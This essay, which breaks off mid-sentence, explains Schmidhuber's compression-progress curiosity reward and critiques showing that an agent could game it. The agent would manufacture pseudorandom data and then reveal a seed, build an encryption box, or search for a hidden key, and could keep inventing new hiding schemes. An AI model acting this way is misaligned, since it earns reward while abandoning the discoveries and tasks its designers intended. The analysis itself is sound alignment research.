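# Earning curiosity reward from self-made learnable data

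## The reward for compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed rewarding a learning agent for compression progress, which it makes whenever it finds a shorter way to encode everything it has observed so far. Could such an agent earn the reward by producing data with a pattern it can easily learn, while finding out nothing about the rest of the world?

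The proposal belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Usually the reward comes from outside, such as for winning a game or reaching a place on a map. In realistic settings such rewards are often rare, and an agent that has not yet found one has nothing to guide its actions. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) surveys the different versions. Some reward visits to rarely seen states, and others reward wrong predictions or changes in the agent's beliefs, while compression progress rewards the number of bits saved.

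### Prediction and compression

A compressor gives short codes to likely events and long codes to rare ones. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a horse race to show how much this can save. The same eight horses race many times, and someone wants to transmit the list of winners. Labels of equal length take three bits per race. But if one horse wins half the races, the next three win a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, and the remaining four each win one race in 64, a better code uses one, two, three and four bits for the first four horses and six bits for each of the others. This code averages two bits per race. In general, the best code length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits.

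The saving in the horse race comes entirely from knowing the odds, and the same holds for any stream of data. If a predictor assigns a probability to each next symbol based on the symbols before it, arithmetic coding can use those probabilities to produce a code whose total length is about the sum of −log₂ p over the symbols that occurred, where p is the probability assigned to each. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression therefore depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are. The converse also holds, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) states that "compressing well means modeling well". Training a language model to predict the next fragment of text also trains a text compressor.

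### The shortest possible description

Some regularities do not show up in symbol frequencies. The digits of π look random, and a learner that studies only the frequencies in a window of recent digits will predict the next one no better than by guessing. Yet a short program can print any number of them. Kolmogorov complexity measures this more general kind of regularity. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Switching between suitable universal programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

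Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and output the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program needs a fixed set of instructions plus, in Bédard's encoding, about 41 bits to specify the number one million. If the instructions take a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it outputs a string that supposedly has no program that short, which is a contradiction. If the instructions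 take more, a larger threshold produces the same contradiction. Bédard presents the proof as a formal version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself describes the number in nineteen syllables.

A program can still approach the true value from above by running every program up to a certain length for a fixed number of steps, noting the shortest one that has output the string, then repeating with more steps (Vitányi, 2020, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*). The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor will find, and no complicated mathematical constructs like π, so the size of the compressed file is not far above the true complexity. This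 assumption is reasonable for photographs and genomes, but much less safe for data that an agent has computed for itself, which can contain such constructs.

### The agent and its two loops

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out the scheme in four steps:

1. The agent stores its whole history, meaning every action, observation and reward.
2. It spends part of its computing time on a compressor, such as a neural network that learns to predict some of the history from the rest.
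3. Whenever the compressor learns to encode the history in fewer bits, the agent receives intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. A reinforcement learner, the controller, chooses actions so as to maximise the total of such rewards that it expects over the rest of the agent's life.

To argue that storing everything is feasible, Schmidhuber estimates that if half the synapses in a human brain held raw data at six bits each, they could record a whole lifetime at roughly 100,000 bits per second, about the rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

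To pay for bits saved, the agent needs a measure of how good a compressor is. Write h for the history and p for a program that reproduces h without loss. The measure is then simply

C(p, h) = l(p),

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. Because p has to reproduce the history exactly, its length covers both the rules it has found and every exception to them. In a later restatement, Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, puts it as the bits needed to specify the predictor plus the bits needed to specify where the history departs from its predictions. The smallest value C could ever take is, in essence, the Kolmogorov complexity of the history. (A variant of the measure also charges for running time.) The reward is the difference between two such lengths:

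reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both compressors must be tested on the same history h, so that only a change in the compressor can produce reward. If the agent instead compared the old compressor's performance on yesterday's data with the new compressor's performance on today's, it could look at something too irregular to compress one day and a blank wall the next, and its bits per observation would fall sharply although it had learned nothing.

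If the history h stays fixed while the compressor repeatedly improves, the rewards add up to the length of the first program minus the length of the last. That total cannot exceed the first program's length minus the Kolmogorov complexity of h, so to keep earning reward, an agent has to bring in new data.

The controller and the compressor run in parallel loops. In the controller's loop, the agent picks an action, observes the result, checks whether any curiosity reward has arrived, and updates how it chooses actions. The compressor's loop copies the current history, measures the current compressor's performance on it, runs a learning algorithm to look for a better compressor, measures the result on the same copy, and issues the difference as reward. One pass of the compressor's loop may take many time steps, and part of it can happen while the agent "sleeps". Reward can therefore arrive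 long after the action that supplied the data, which makes it hard for the controller to work out which of its earlier actions earned it.

Measuring a compressor on the entire history also takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the working systems up to 2010 looked at only parts of it. These systems therefore only approximated the theory's same-history rule. He also acknowledges that a system that checks only recent data may not detect that its compressor has become worse on older data.

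### A worked example

An agent's history might consist of one ten-bit block appearing 100 times in a row, for a total of 1,000 bits. Before the compressor learns this pattern, it stores all 1,000 bits as they came. Afterwards, it stores a program containing the block (10 bits), the number 100 (7 bits) and an instruction to repeat the block that many times (say, 43 bits). This program is 60 bits long, so the agent earns a reward of 1,000 − 60 = 940. (The program lengths are round figures for illustration.)

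The agent then watches another 1,000 bits of the same pattern. Its compressor already has the rule, so it encodes all 2,000 bits by changing the count from 100 to 200, which brings its program to 61 bits. Further study doesn't yield a shorter program, so the length is 61 bits before and after, and the reward is zero.

If the agent had observed all 2,000 bits before it learned the rule, it would have earned a reward of 2,000 − 61 = 1,939 at once. The reward for a rule grows with the amount of stored data that the rule explains, but the agent receives it only once. Schmidhuber describes the reward as the first derivative of compressibility, or the steepness of the learning curve. The curve is flat for a simple pattern that the agent already knows, so the agent earns no reward for it.

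### Dark rooms and white noise

Schmidhuber's 2007 lecture, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, gives two extreme cases that show why the reward has to follow improvement. In one, an agent with a camera stays in the dark. Its observations never change and compress to almost nothing, so a reward for compressibility would keep it there forever. With a reward for compression progress, the agent may earn a little at the start, while the compressor learns that the next frame will also be black. After that, the old program and the new one have the same length, so the agent earns nothing. Schmidhuber contrasts this with a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents act to make their own observations predictable. Friston and colleagues themselves report the standard objection that such an agent ought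 to retire to a dark room and cover its ears.

The other case is an agent in front of a screen of white noise, where every bit is a fair coin flip. The old compressor needs 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 bits of noise. By the counting argument above, practically any successor needs just as many, so the reward is again zero.

Including the length of the model in C matters because a big enough neural network can memorise 1,000 random bits and then "predict" every one of them when it goes over its history again. A reward for fewer errors on past data would increase, but the network now has to store the 1,000 bits in its parameters, so C has not fallen. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe memorisation as an even trade, in which each bit added to the model saves about one bit in the encoding of the data. A discovery saves more than that for each bit added.

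Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward in proportion to their predictor's errors, on the assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its errors are large. That assumption fails on white noise. Any predictor gets about 500 of every 1,000 coin flips wrong, however long it trains, so a controller that maximises this reward will keep the agent watching the noise. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. In follow-up work in 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. One version used a second network that learned to forecast how much the predictor was about to change. Noise pushes the predictor's parameters in all directions, but over time the pushes largely cancel, so the forecast change and the reward both stay small.

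With the newer reward, an agent can also learn where to find things it can learn. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds a noise generator. After a few boxes, the controller has learned the only policy it needs, which is to open the next unopened red box. The example works the same way no matter who filled the boxes.

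### Limited observers

The 1990 reward also failed on data with a pattern that the predictor was too weak to find, because such data produce lasting errors just as noise does. Compression progress gives no reward for these data until the compressor finds the pattern. Whether a stream counts as noise or as something still to be learned therefore depends on the observer. Schmidhuber writes explicitly for "computationally limited" observers, and the scheme makes little sense for any other kind, because an observer that always found the shortest program at once could never improve its compression.

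Time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a given number of steps, makes the point exact. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is fixed, but its time-bounded complexity can fall as more steps are allowed, sometimes suddenly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat each drop as a breakthrough that extra computation made possible. Schmidhuber can also set aside the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity, because the reward depends only on the lengths of two programs that the agent actually has. If the compressor cannot find some patterns, the controller will learn not to spend effort on producing them.

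The controller must guess where the next drop will come before making the effort to find it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that recent success is the best general guide. Under two broad assumptions about which strings an agent is likely to meet, they prove that expected further progress shrinks exponentially with the time since the last drop. The proof concerns running times that no physical machine could reach, so they also ran every program up to a set length in three very simple computing systems. The number of programs ranged from about 34 million in one system to 2.3 billion in another, and each ran for up to 100,000 steps. The same trend appeared in all three systems. For a curious agent, the resulting rule is to stay with whatever has recently produced progress, and the agent could apply it just as well to a data source it had built itself.

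### Why explaining the past should help

Schmidhuber argues that shorter descriptions of the past are useful because they usually reflect some regularity that will recur, and so help an agent to predict and plan. His main example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that greatly compresses the record of falling apples and can also be used to predict how the next apple will fall. He explicitly assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help with predicting the future and solving externally set tasks.

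When external rewards are rare, a built-in drive to learn regularities may save a great deal of computing time. Some learning methods could in theory discover whether curiosity is useful in a given world without such a drive, but they can be enormously slow. Schmidhuber points to several of the early experiments, in which intrinsic reward sped up the collection of external reward. He also concedes that one can always design an environment in which the bias towards regularities makes an agent do worse, and says he assumes a world that is "benign enough".

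The premise is most plausible when the history records the same world in which later tasks will arise. Newton's law of gravity is useful because it also applies to the next apple that falls. But the history also includes the results of the agent's own actions, as Schmidhuber intended. He defines curiosity as the desire "to create or discover" regular data, and he counts composers and pure mathematicians among those driven by it. The formula doesn't account for where a regularity came from, so an agent that saves 940 bits on the orbits of the planets receives the same reward as one that saves 940 bits on a pattern it typed into its own notebook.

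## Making a random-looking stream and then revealing its secret

An agent that types a familiar pattern into its notebook earns no reward, because its compressor already has the rule. To collect a large reward at will, the agent needs data that its compressor must at first store at full length and can later shorten to almost nothing. Cryptographic programs can produce such data with little computation. In 2009, critics Steve Rayhawk and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent seeking compression progress could exploit these programs, and a commenter on an online forum proposed another version of the idea.

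### Generators, seeds and keys

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that takes a short random input, the seed, and stretches it into a long stream that looks like chance. The same seed always gives the same stream. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder, which is always a whole number from 0 to 15. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can reproduce the list, while someone who sees only the list might think it came from a sixteen-sided die.

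The toy is a poor generator. Its numbers alternate between even and odd, so an observer who notices this can predict one of the four bits in each number. An observer who knows the rule can also simply try all sixteen seeds. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no fast test can tell its output from real chance. Write G(s) for the stream that the generator G makes from a random seed s, u for a truly random stream of the same length, and D for any yes-or-no test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. The requirement is that

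|Pr[D(G(s)) = yes] − Pr[D(u) = yes]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number. Nobody has proved that generators of this kind exist, but modern cryptography relies on programs that seem to meet the requirement.

A compressor can serve as the test D by answering "yes" whenever it shortens a stream by more than ten bits. By the counting argument, it would answer "yes" to fewer than one truly random stream in a thousand. If it shortened the generator's streams much more often than that, it would distinguish them from random ones. So a fast compressor without the seed has to store almost every stream from a secure generator at close to full length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a formal version of this result. To an observer with limited computing time, a secure generator's output is almost as random as data can be and contains essentially no learnable structure. Yet its Kolmogorov complexity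 is low the whole time, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to reproduce it.

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can restore it, and the key serves the same purpose as a seed. One common design feeds the key to a generator and flips the message's bits wherever the generator's stream has a 1. If the message is 1111 and the stream is 0110, the encrypted message is 1001, and flipping the same bits again restores 1111. An encrypted run of ones is therefore the generator's pseudorandom stream with every bit reversed, and it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

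Making such a stream takes far less computation than breaking it. In *The Doghouse*, a post on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains that the work of encrypting grows in proportion to the length of the key, while the work of breaking the encryption multiplies with every added bit. His example is the cipher Threefish, which takes 7.6 processor cycles to encrypt a byte with a 256-bit key and 6.5 cycles with a 1,024-bit key. At that speed, an ordinary processor can encrypt a megabyte in a few milliseconds. Even a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a machine that tested a trillion of them per second would need, on average, more than five billion billion years to find the right one.

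### Rayhawk's thought experiment

Rayhawk put his objection to Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, in a personal communication. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, published it in a two-page conference paper. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a good pseudorandom generator on a random seed of n bits, which it has not yet read, and obtains a stream of 2n bits.
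2. Its compressor finds no pattern in the stream and stores it in about 2n bits.
3. The agent reads the seed. Its compressor then replaces the stored stream with the seed and the generator's code, which together take about n bits.

Looks describes the seed as "unknown but accessible". It might sit in a file that the agent can open but hasn't opened, so no one needs to guard it. The agent has to compute very little, because it only runs the generator once more to confirm that the seed reproduces the stream. The reward arrives as soon as the compressor makes the replacement, and the agent controls the timing by choosing when to open the file.

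If the generator's code takes c bits, the agent saves 2n − (n + c) = n − c bits. With a code of 2,000 bits, the agent would earn nothing from a 2,000-bit seed and 998,000 bits from a one-million-bit seed. The savings have no upper limit, because the code stays the same length however large n becomes.

Doubling the seed is also a modest choice. Generators can stretch a seed much further, and then almost the whole stream becomes reward. Suppose that the seed has 128 bits, the stream has 8,000,000 bits (one megabyte) and the generator's code again takes 2,000 bits. Before the agent reads the seed, its compressor needs 8,000,000 bits for the stream. Afterwards it needs 2,128, so the reward is

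8,000,000 − (128 + 2,000) = 7,997,872.

This is 99.97 per cent of the stream's length. (Reading the seed also adds 128 bits to the history. A careful compressor could store them once and use them both as the record of that observation and as the generator's input, which would save another 128 bits.)

### What a real regularity earns

A real and important regularity in nature can save far fewer bits than the revealed seed did. Slightly more boys than girls are born, roughly 51 in every 100 babies. An agent that didn't know this would use 8,000,000 bits to record 8,000,000 births, one for each baby. Once it knows the odds, it can use a code that takes −log₂ 0.51 ≈ 0.971 bits for each boy and −log₂ 0.49 ≈ 1.029 bits for each girl. That averages about 0.9997 bits per baby and shortens the whole record by about 2,300 bits. Revealing the seed saved almost 3,500 times as much on a record of the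 same length. But the agent can also use the birth ratio to better forecast births outside its record, whereas the seed is useless for anything except the stream it generated.

Schmidhuber's web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* explains why people laugh at a joke whose punch line breaks an expected pattern. The listener's compressor discovers how the punch line relates to what came before, which "saves a few bits of storage". By the same measure, revealing the seed of a megabyte of pseudorandom data would earn more curiosity reward than a million jokes.

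Given a long enough record of falling objects, discovering Newton's law of gravity could earn more reward than revealing any one seed. But natural data seldom offer a saving of 99.97 per cent that the compressor has not already found. The compressor usually finds such a strong pattern early, as in a film of a blank wall, and when a pattern is harder to find, much of the data is often noise that will never compress. A pseudorandom stream, by contrast, is completely regular, but its pattern stays completely hidden until the agent reads the seed.

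The seed also fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's definition of an interesting object very well. They consider an agent that has already compressed its past observations and then meets a new object. The object may be noise, or it may contain a pattern of its own, which gives local progress. They call the object most interesting when compressing it together with the stored data allows a shorter description of the old data. A revealed seed is 128 random bits with no pattern of its own, but it shortens the description of a stored megabyte to almost nothing.

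### Yudkowsky's encryption box

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI co-produced the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, where Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress in New York on 3 October 2009. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalled objecting during the questions. He had agreed that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said that an agent maximising the reward would build something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros with a cryptographic key and then reveals the key.

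In a fuller version of the idea, the box that the agent builds also draws its own random key, encrypts a very regular message such as eight million ones in a row, and sends the result to the agent's sensors. Without the key, the agent's compressor has to store about eight million bits. The box then displays the key, and the agent decrypts the stream and finds only ones. Its compressor now needs to store only the key, the cipher's code and a short instruction to write "1" eight million times. The saving is nearly the same as in the example with the 128-bit seed.

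The message has to be regular because the compressor must still store whatever is left after decryption. If the box encrypted eight million coin flips, the agent would still have to store all of them after learning the key, so the reveal would earn nothing. Rayhawk's version needs no message because the generator's stream is itself the data.

Here the secret stays inside the box until the reveal. Most of the agent's work is building the box, and then it only has to decrypt the stream once the key appears. The reward comes shortly after the reveal, which the agent can schedule when it designs the box. Looks's version of Rayhawk's argument leaves the source of the random seed unspecified, while here the seed comes from the box, which is outside the agent.

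The account of the 2009 exchange comes from Yudkowsky's side. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists an audio file of Schmidhuber's talk but no transcript, and Schmidhuber links to videos of the talk lasting 10, 20 and 40 minutes. There appears to be no published transcript of the questions, and no published reply by Schmidhuber to the encryption objection. He probably knew of Rayhawk's version by 2010, because Looks thanks both men for "helpful discussion", but Looks doesn't report what Schmidhuber thought of the argument.

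Yudkowsky's summary also overstates Schmidhuber's proposal. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky mockingly presents compression progress as "the one true utility function", the only goal an AI would ever need. On his web page, Schmidhuber combines the intrinsic reward with any external reward, for example by adding the two. The box is still a problem for the combined reward. If an agent receives one unit of reward per bit saved, it will neglect any external task worth less than the millions of units it could earn from the box in the same time. A designer could scale down the intrinsic reward, but this would reduce the reward for real discoveries by the same factor.

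### A key that the agent must find by trial

In the forum version, nobody reveals the secret. One player picks a key for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits. The first k bits of the key are random and the rest are zero. The player uses the key to generate a few terabytes of random-looking data, for example by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the data to the other player. The other player knows how the game works but has to find the k unknown bits by trying the possibilities. After finding the key, the other player can compress the terabytes to kilobytes, and the two can play again with a new key.

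The person who made the key never has to reveal it. The player searches for it by generating a small piece of the stream from each candidate key and comparing it with the data, and earns the reward when the search succeeds. Each additional unknown bit doubles the search, so k sets the difficulty precisely. For a player who can test a billion keys per second, searching 20 unknown bits takes about a thousandth of a second at most. With 40 bits, the search takes nine minutes on average, and with 60 bits it takes about 18 years. Going from 20 to 60 unknown bits hardly changes the saving, because 40 extra bits of key are negligible next to terabytes of data.

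The commenter meant the game as an objection to Schmidhuber's theory of beauty. If people enjoyed compressing what had seemed incompressible, they should find the game delightful, and the commenter thought they obviously wouldn't. Looks likewise remarks that most people would find the compression progress in Rayhawk's example very uninteresting. This objection is about human psychology, and Schmidhuber could answer that people are poor at running ciphers in their heads. A person who watches a computer find the key may never compress anything in their own memory. That answer wouldn't apply to an artificial agent with a cipher program in its compressor.

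In the forum discussion, someone compared the game to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The commenter disagreed. A player of the AES game leaves the reward mechanism untouched and really does find a shorter description of its history, using a method the formula allows. Better protection of the reward signal would therefore not prevent the game, and the same is true of Rayhawk's seed and Yudkowsky's box.

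### What the exploit requires

The compressor has to be limited. Looks points out that an agent with unlimited computing time would gain nothing from reading Rayhawk's seed. Its compressor could store the first part of the stream together with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that part, then prints the rest. In the eight-million-bit example, the first 140 bits or so would almost certainly be enough to identify the seed. The stored program would be about as short as it is with the seed itself, and the compressor could have adopted it before the reveal. But the search would take longer than the age of the universe many times over, which puts it out of reach of Schmidhuber's limited observers. (Looks also considers what happens when the measure of compression includes a charge for running time.)

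The compressor must still be powerful enough to run the generator and to discover that the revealed number is the generator's seed. Looks accordingly says that the exploit depends on which compression programs the agent can find. A small neural network that predicts the next video frame from the previous few couldn't use the seed even if it appeared on a screen, so its description of the stream would stay at eight million bits. The exploit therefore becomes available only as agents become able to work with programs, and it disappears only for an agent with far more computing power than any real one will have.

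The generator's output has to look random to the particular compressor. With the toy generator, an agent that noticed the alternation of even and odd would save a quarter of the data before the reveal. It would be rewarded for this saving too, so a weak generator doesn't necessarily reduce the total reward. But an agent that had already learned the flaw would store each new stream in the shorter form from the start, so revealing the seed would save less. A secure generator prevents such early savings, whatever the agent has learned about its past output.

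Finally, the seed must not be usable from the history before the agent has stored the stream. A seed that the agent chose itself is therefore a weak source of reward. Suppose the agent thinks of a 128-bit number, types it into a generator and watches the output. Schmidhuber's agent records all its actions, so the number enters the history before the stream does. A compressor that could use a revealed seed can use this one too. The agent may earn a reward the first time, while its compressor is still learning that such streams follow from the number typed just before. Once the compressor has learned this, it can predict a new stream from the first bit onward, so the stream earns the agent no reward.

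The agent could try to avoid this by deleting the seed or keeping it in a part of its memory that the compressor doesn't examine. Schmidhuber's complete history rules this out, but the trick might have worked on the early working systems, which examined only parts of the history. Even then, if the agent follows a fixed program, its code and observations determine the numbers it chooses, so a compressor that learned to model the agent's behaviour could in principle work them out.

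Fresh randomness from outside has none of these weaknesses. For example, if the encryption box takes its key from the timing of radioactive decays, nothing in the agent's history determines the key. Even if the agent designed the box and knows the cipher, the message and the time of the reveal, it still has to store the stream at full length until the key appears. The agent only has to supply the box, because the decays provide a new key each time.

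### Unforeseen maxima

Yudkowsky used the encryption box to make a more general point about how people judge such proposals. Schmidhuber supported his reward by listing attractive activities it would encourage, such as science, art and music. The list shows that these activities earn reward, but not that they earn the most, and an agent that maximises a function will do whatever scores highest among the options it can find. To show that science scores highest, the proposer would have to compare it with every other option, including those nobody has thought of, while a critic can refute the claim by finding one option that scores higher.

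In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky also explains why proposers tend to miss such options. People looking for ways to score well on a function probably discard ideas that seem silly or worthless before working out how well they would score. Nobody who wants an artificial scientist would think of a machine that encrypts ones, but the agent has no reason to discard that idea. In Yudkowsky's words, the agent may be "searching a larger policy space than you can search".

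Testing may not reveal the problem either, because an agent's options depend on its abilities. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that its programmers reward for producing smiles. At first, it can do so only by making people happy, and its behaviour looks excellent. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and when the programmers forbid that, it looks for ways to make brains produce their own opiates. A reward for compression progress could have the same problem. A simple robot in a room full of toys would never build a cipher, so its designers could watch it explore for years without seeing any sign that building one would earn more reward.

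Yudkowsky said that the encryption box "was the maximum" of Schmidhuber's function. He gave no proof, but the claim is close to correct in one sense. If a compressor can store data uncompressed when its predictions fail, each newly observed bit adds at most about one bit to the stored description. The agent earns reward only by removing bits from that description, so it can never earn more than about one unit per observed bit, plus the length of its first program. In the example with the 128-bit seed, the agent observes 8,000,128 bits and earns 7,997,872 units. No experiment, theory or work of art could earn it more than a tiny fraction of a per cent extra for the same amount of data.

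The calculation treats observed bits as the scarce resource, but an agent's time is also limited. Building a reliable box could take much longer than opening the next of Schmidhuber's red boxes, and one megabyte would hardly justify the effort if the agent had to invent cryptography first. Once the box is built, each further megabyte takes milliseconds to produce, so the comparison depends mostly on whether the agent earns as much reward from later streams as from the first.

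## How long manufactured data keeps paying

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether an encryption box's second key earns as much reward as its first, but Schmidhuber's formula is precise enough to work out the answer, which depends on how one defines a compressor.

### The second key

The formula compares an old and a new compressor on the same history. After the box displays its second key, that history contains both streams and both keys. The old compressor has already used one revealed key, so the agent earns a second reward only if the compressor has to change to use another.

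Suppose the compressor is a general method that takes any history and returns a short encoding of it. In the first round, it learned to try numbers from the history as keys and to replace a stream with any key that reproduces it. This method also works for the second key. Given the full history, the old compressor already encodes the second stream in 128 bits. The new one can do no better, so the reward is zero. The encoding shrank by almost eight million bits when the key appeared, but only because the history had changed, and such changes earn no reward under the same-history rule.

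Suppose instead that the compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history. It adds new data as they arrive, using the rules it already has, and the agent later looks for a shorter program. When the second stream arrives, none of those rules shortens it, so the program stores all eight million bits. After the reveal, the agent can replace them with the key. The new program reproduces the same history and is 7,999,872 bits shorter. This is slightly more than the agent earned in the first round, because the program already contains the generator's code. A familiar repeating pattern still earns nothing, because the program has its rule before the data arrive, whereas it gets the key to a keyed stream only afterward.

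The table shows both interpretations over several rounds. Each stream has 8,000,000 bits and each seed has 128. The generator's code takes 2,000 bits, including any instruction to look for seeds.

| Round | General method: bits for the new stream, old → new compressor | Reward | Stored program: bits for the new stream, old → new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000,000 → 2,128 | 7,997,872 | 8,000,000 → 2,128 | 7,997,872 |
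| 2 | 128 → 128 | 0 | 8,000,000 → 128 | 7,999,872 |
| 3 | 128 → 128 | 0 | 8,000,000 → 128 | 7,999,872 |
| Total after 10 rounds | | 7,997,872 | | 79,996,720 |

Schmidhuber's text gives some support to both interpretations. He measures a compressor by the length of a program that reproduces one particular history, which suggests a stored program. But in the compressor's loop, the agent takes the compressor from the previous pass and measures it on the current history, which has since grown. A program that only prints the old history would fail this test. His usual example of a compressor, a neural network that predicts parts of the history from other parts, is also a general method. The general-method interpretation therefore fits the procedure better, and a designer who adopts it removes most of the reward from repeated keys.

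This protection works only if the compressor can use a late observation to re-encode an earlier one. Schmidhuber allows for this when he writes that a network may "predict or postdict" historic data. But many predictors read the history in order and predict each symbol only from those before it. Such a predictor reaches the second stream before the second key, so it needs eight million bits to encode the stream even if it has learned the trick perfectly. It can avoid this only by storing the key in its own parameters, which changes the compressor, so the agent earns the reward again.

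In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape and colleagues discuss this division between what a compressor keeps in its parameters and what it finds in the history. They note that knowledge can be moved between the two, for example by giving a fixed compression program a dictionary to read before the text. They split compression progress into learning progress, which comes from changing the parameters, and coherence progress, which comes from a new observation that fits with the old ones. The second key brings only coherence progress to a general method that already includes the trick.

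Repeated keys would earn reward again if a designer rewarded coherence progress. Schaul and colleagues define the similarity of two sets of observations as the sum of their separate compressed lengths minus their compressed length together. For a stream and its key, this is 8,000,000 + 128 − 128 = 8,000,000 bits, ignoring small overheads. Coherence is this similarity averaged over the different ways of dividing the history in two. About half the divisions separate the key from its stream, so each new key would increase coherence by about four million bits.

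Even if the reward follows the general-method interpretation, an agent can earn more by changing how it hides the key. After two rounds, the history has about 16 million places where a 128-bit key could begin, and a compressor that tests a billion keys per second can try them all in under 0.02 seconds. If the box instead displays two numbers that the compressor must add to obtain the key, there are about 128 trillion pairs, and testing them all would take a day and a half. A compressor that learns which two numbers to add has improved, so the agent collects nearly eight million units again. Further keys hidden the same way earn nothing, so to keep earning reward, the agent has to keep inventing new ways to hide keys.

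### Streams without a reveal

If nobody reveals the key, a secure stream earns nothing under either interpretation, because no compressor with realistic computing time can shorten it. Weaker generators are different. The toy generator with sixteen seeds, for example, belongs to the family of linear congruential generators, which follow the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m.

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can learn this family. When m was fixed, they predicted sequences whose values of a and c were not in the training data, for m as large as 2³². When m was also unseen, they succeeded for m up to 2¹⁶.

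Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to 50 million parameters on a harder family, which scrambles each number before releasing it. The models learned to predict these sequences for m up to 2²². The number of terms they had to see before they could predict the rest grew with the square root of m, so making m 64 times larger requires eight times as many terms. An agent with such a network as its compressor would earn reward while the network learned the family. After that, new seeds would earn nothing, because the network could already predict their sequences.

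The digits of π show that a public rule can be as hard for a statistical learner to find as a secret seed. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) measures how many bits per symbol a model needs for several sequences with known rules:

- For the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, in which each term is a simple function of the binary digits of its position, the cost fell to 0.04 bits by the millionth term.
- For a sequence that marks which numbers are prime, it settled at 0.28 bits. A predictor that knows only how primes thin out among larger numbers needs 0.37.
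- For the binary digits of π, it stayed at one bit throughout, the same as for coin flips.

A compressor that searches through programs could still discover how to compute π. If the program takes 1,000 bits and the history contains a million digits, the agent earns about 999,000 units of reward. Digits that arrive after the agent has found the rule earn it nothing more under either interpretation. Unlike an encryption box, which can draw a fresh key, π can't be changed to give the agent a new rule to learn.

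The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, a measure that separates π from both noise and simple patterns. An object's logical depth is the time a universal computer needs to generate it from an incompressible input. A long row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random sequence is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the sequence and prints it. In an abstract that Bédard reproduces, Bennett counts the human body and the digits of π among objects with "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an earlier description in which Bennett called a deep structure "superficially random but subtly redundant".

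A pseudorandom stream is shallow, though it may seem to match that description, because the seed and the generator reproduce a megabyte in milliseconds. Logical depth measures how long the short program takes to run, not how long it would take to find. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains the slow-growth law that Bennett proved, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. An agent that wants to make deep data must therefore compute for a long time, while it can make shallow data with a hidden key using very little computation.

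### What a limited learner can gain from a simple rule

Running a program adds almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity. If the program f turns the input x into the output f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a fixed constant. The reason is that x, f and an instruction to run f on x together describe the output completely. By this measure, the chess program AlphaZero learned next to nothing. It started from the rules alone and improved by playing against itself, and a short program can describe the whole procedure. Yet the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

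*From Entropy to Epiplexity* resolves this puzzle by giving the observer a time limit. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the possible data X and finish within a time limit T. The best of them, P*, minimises

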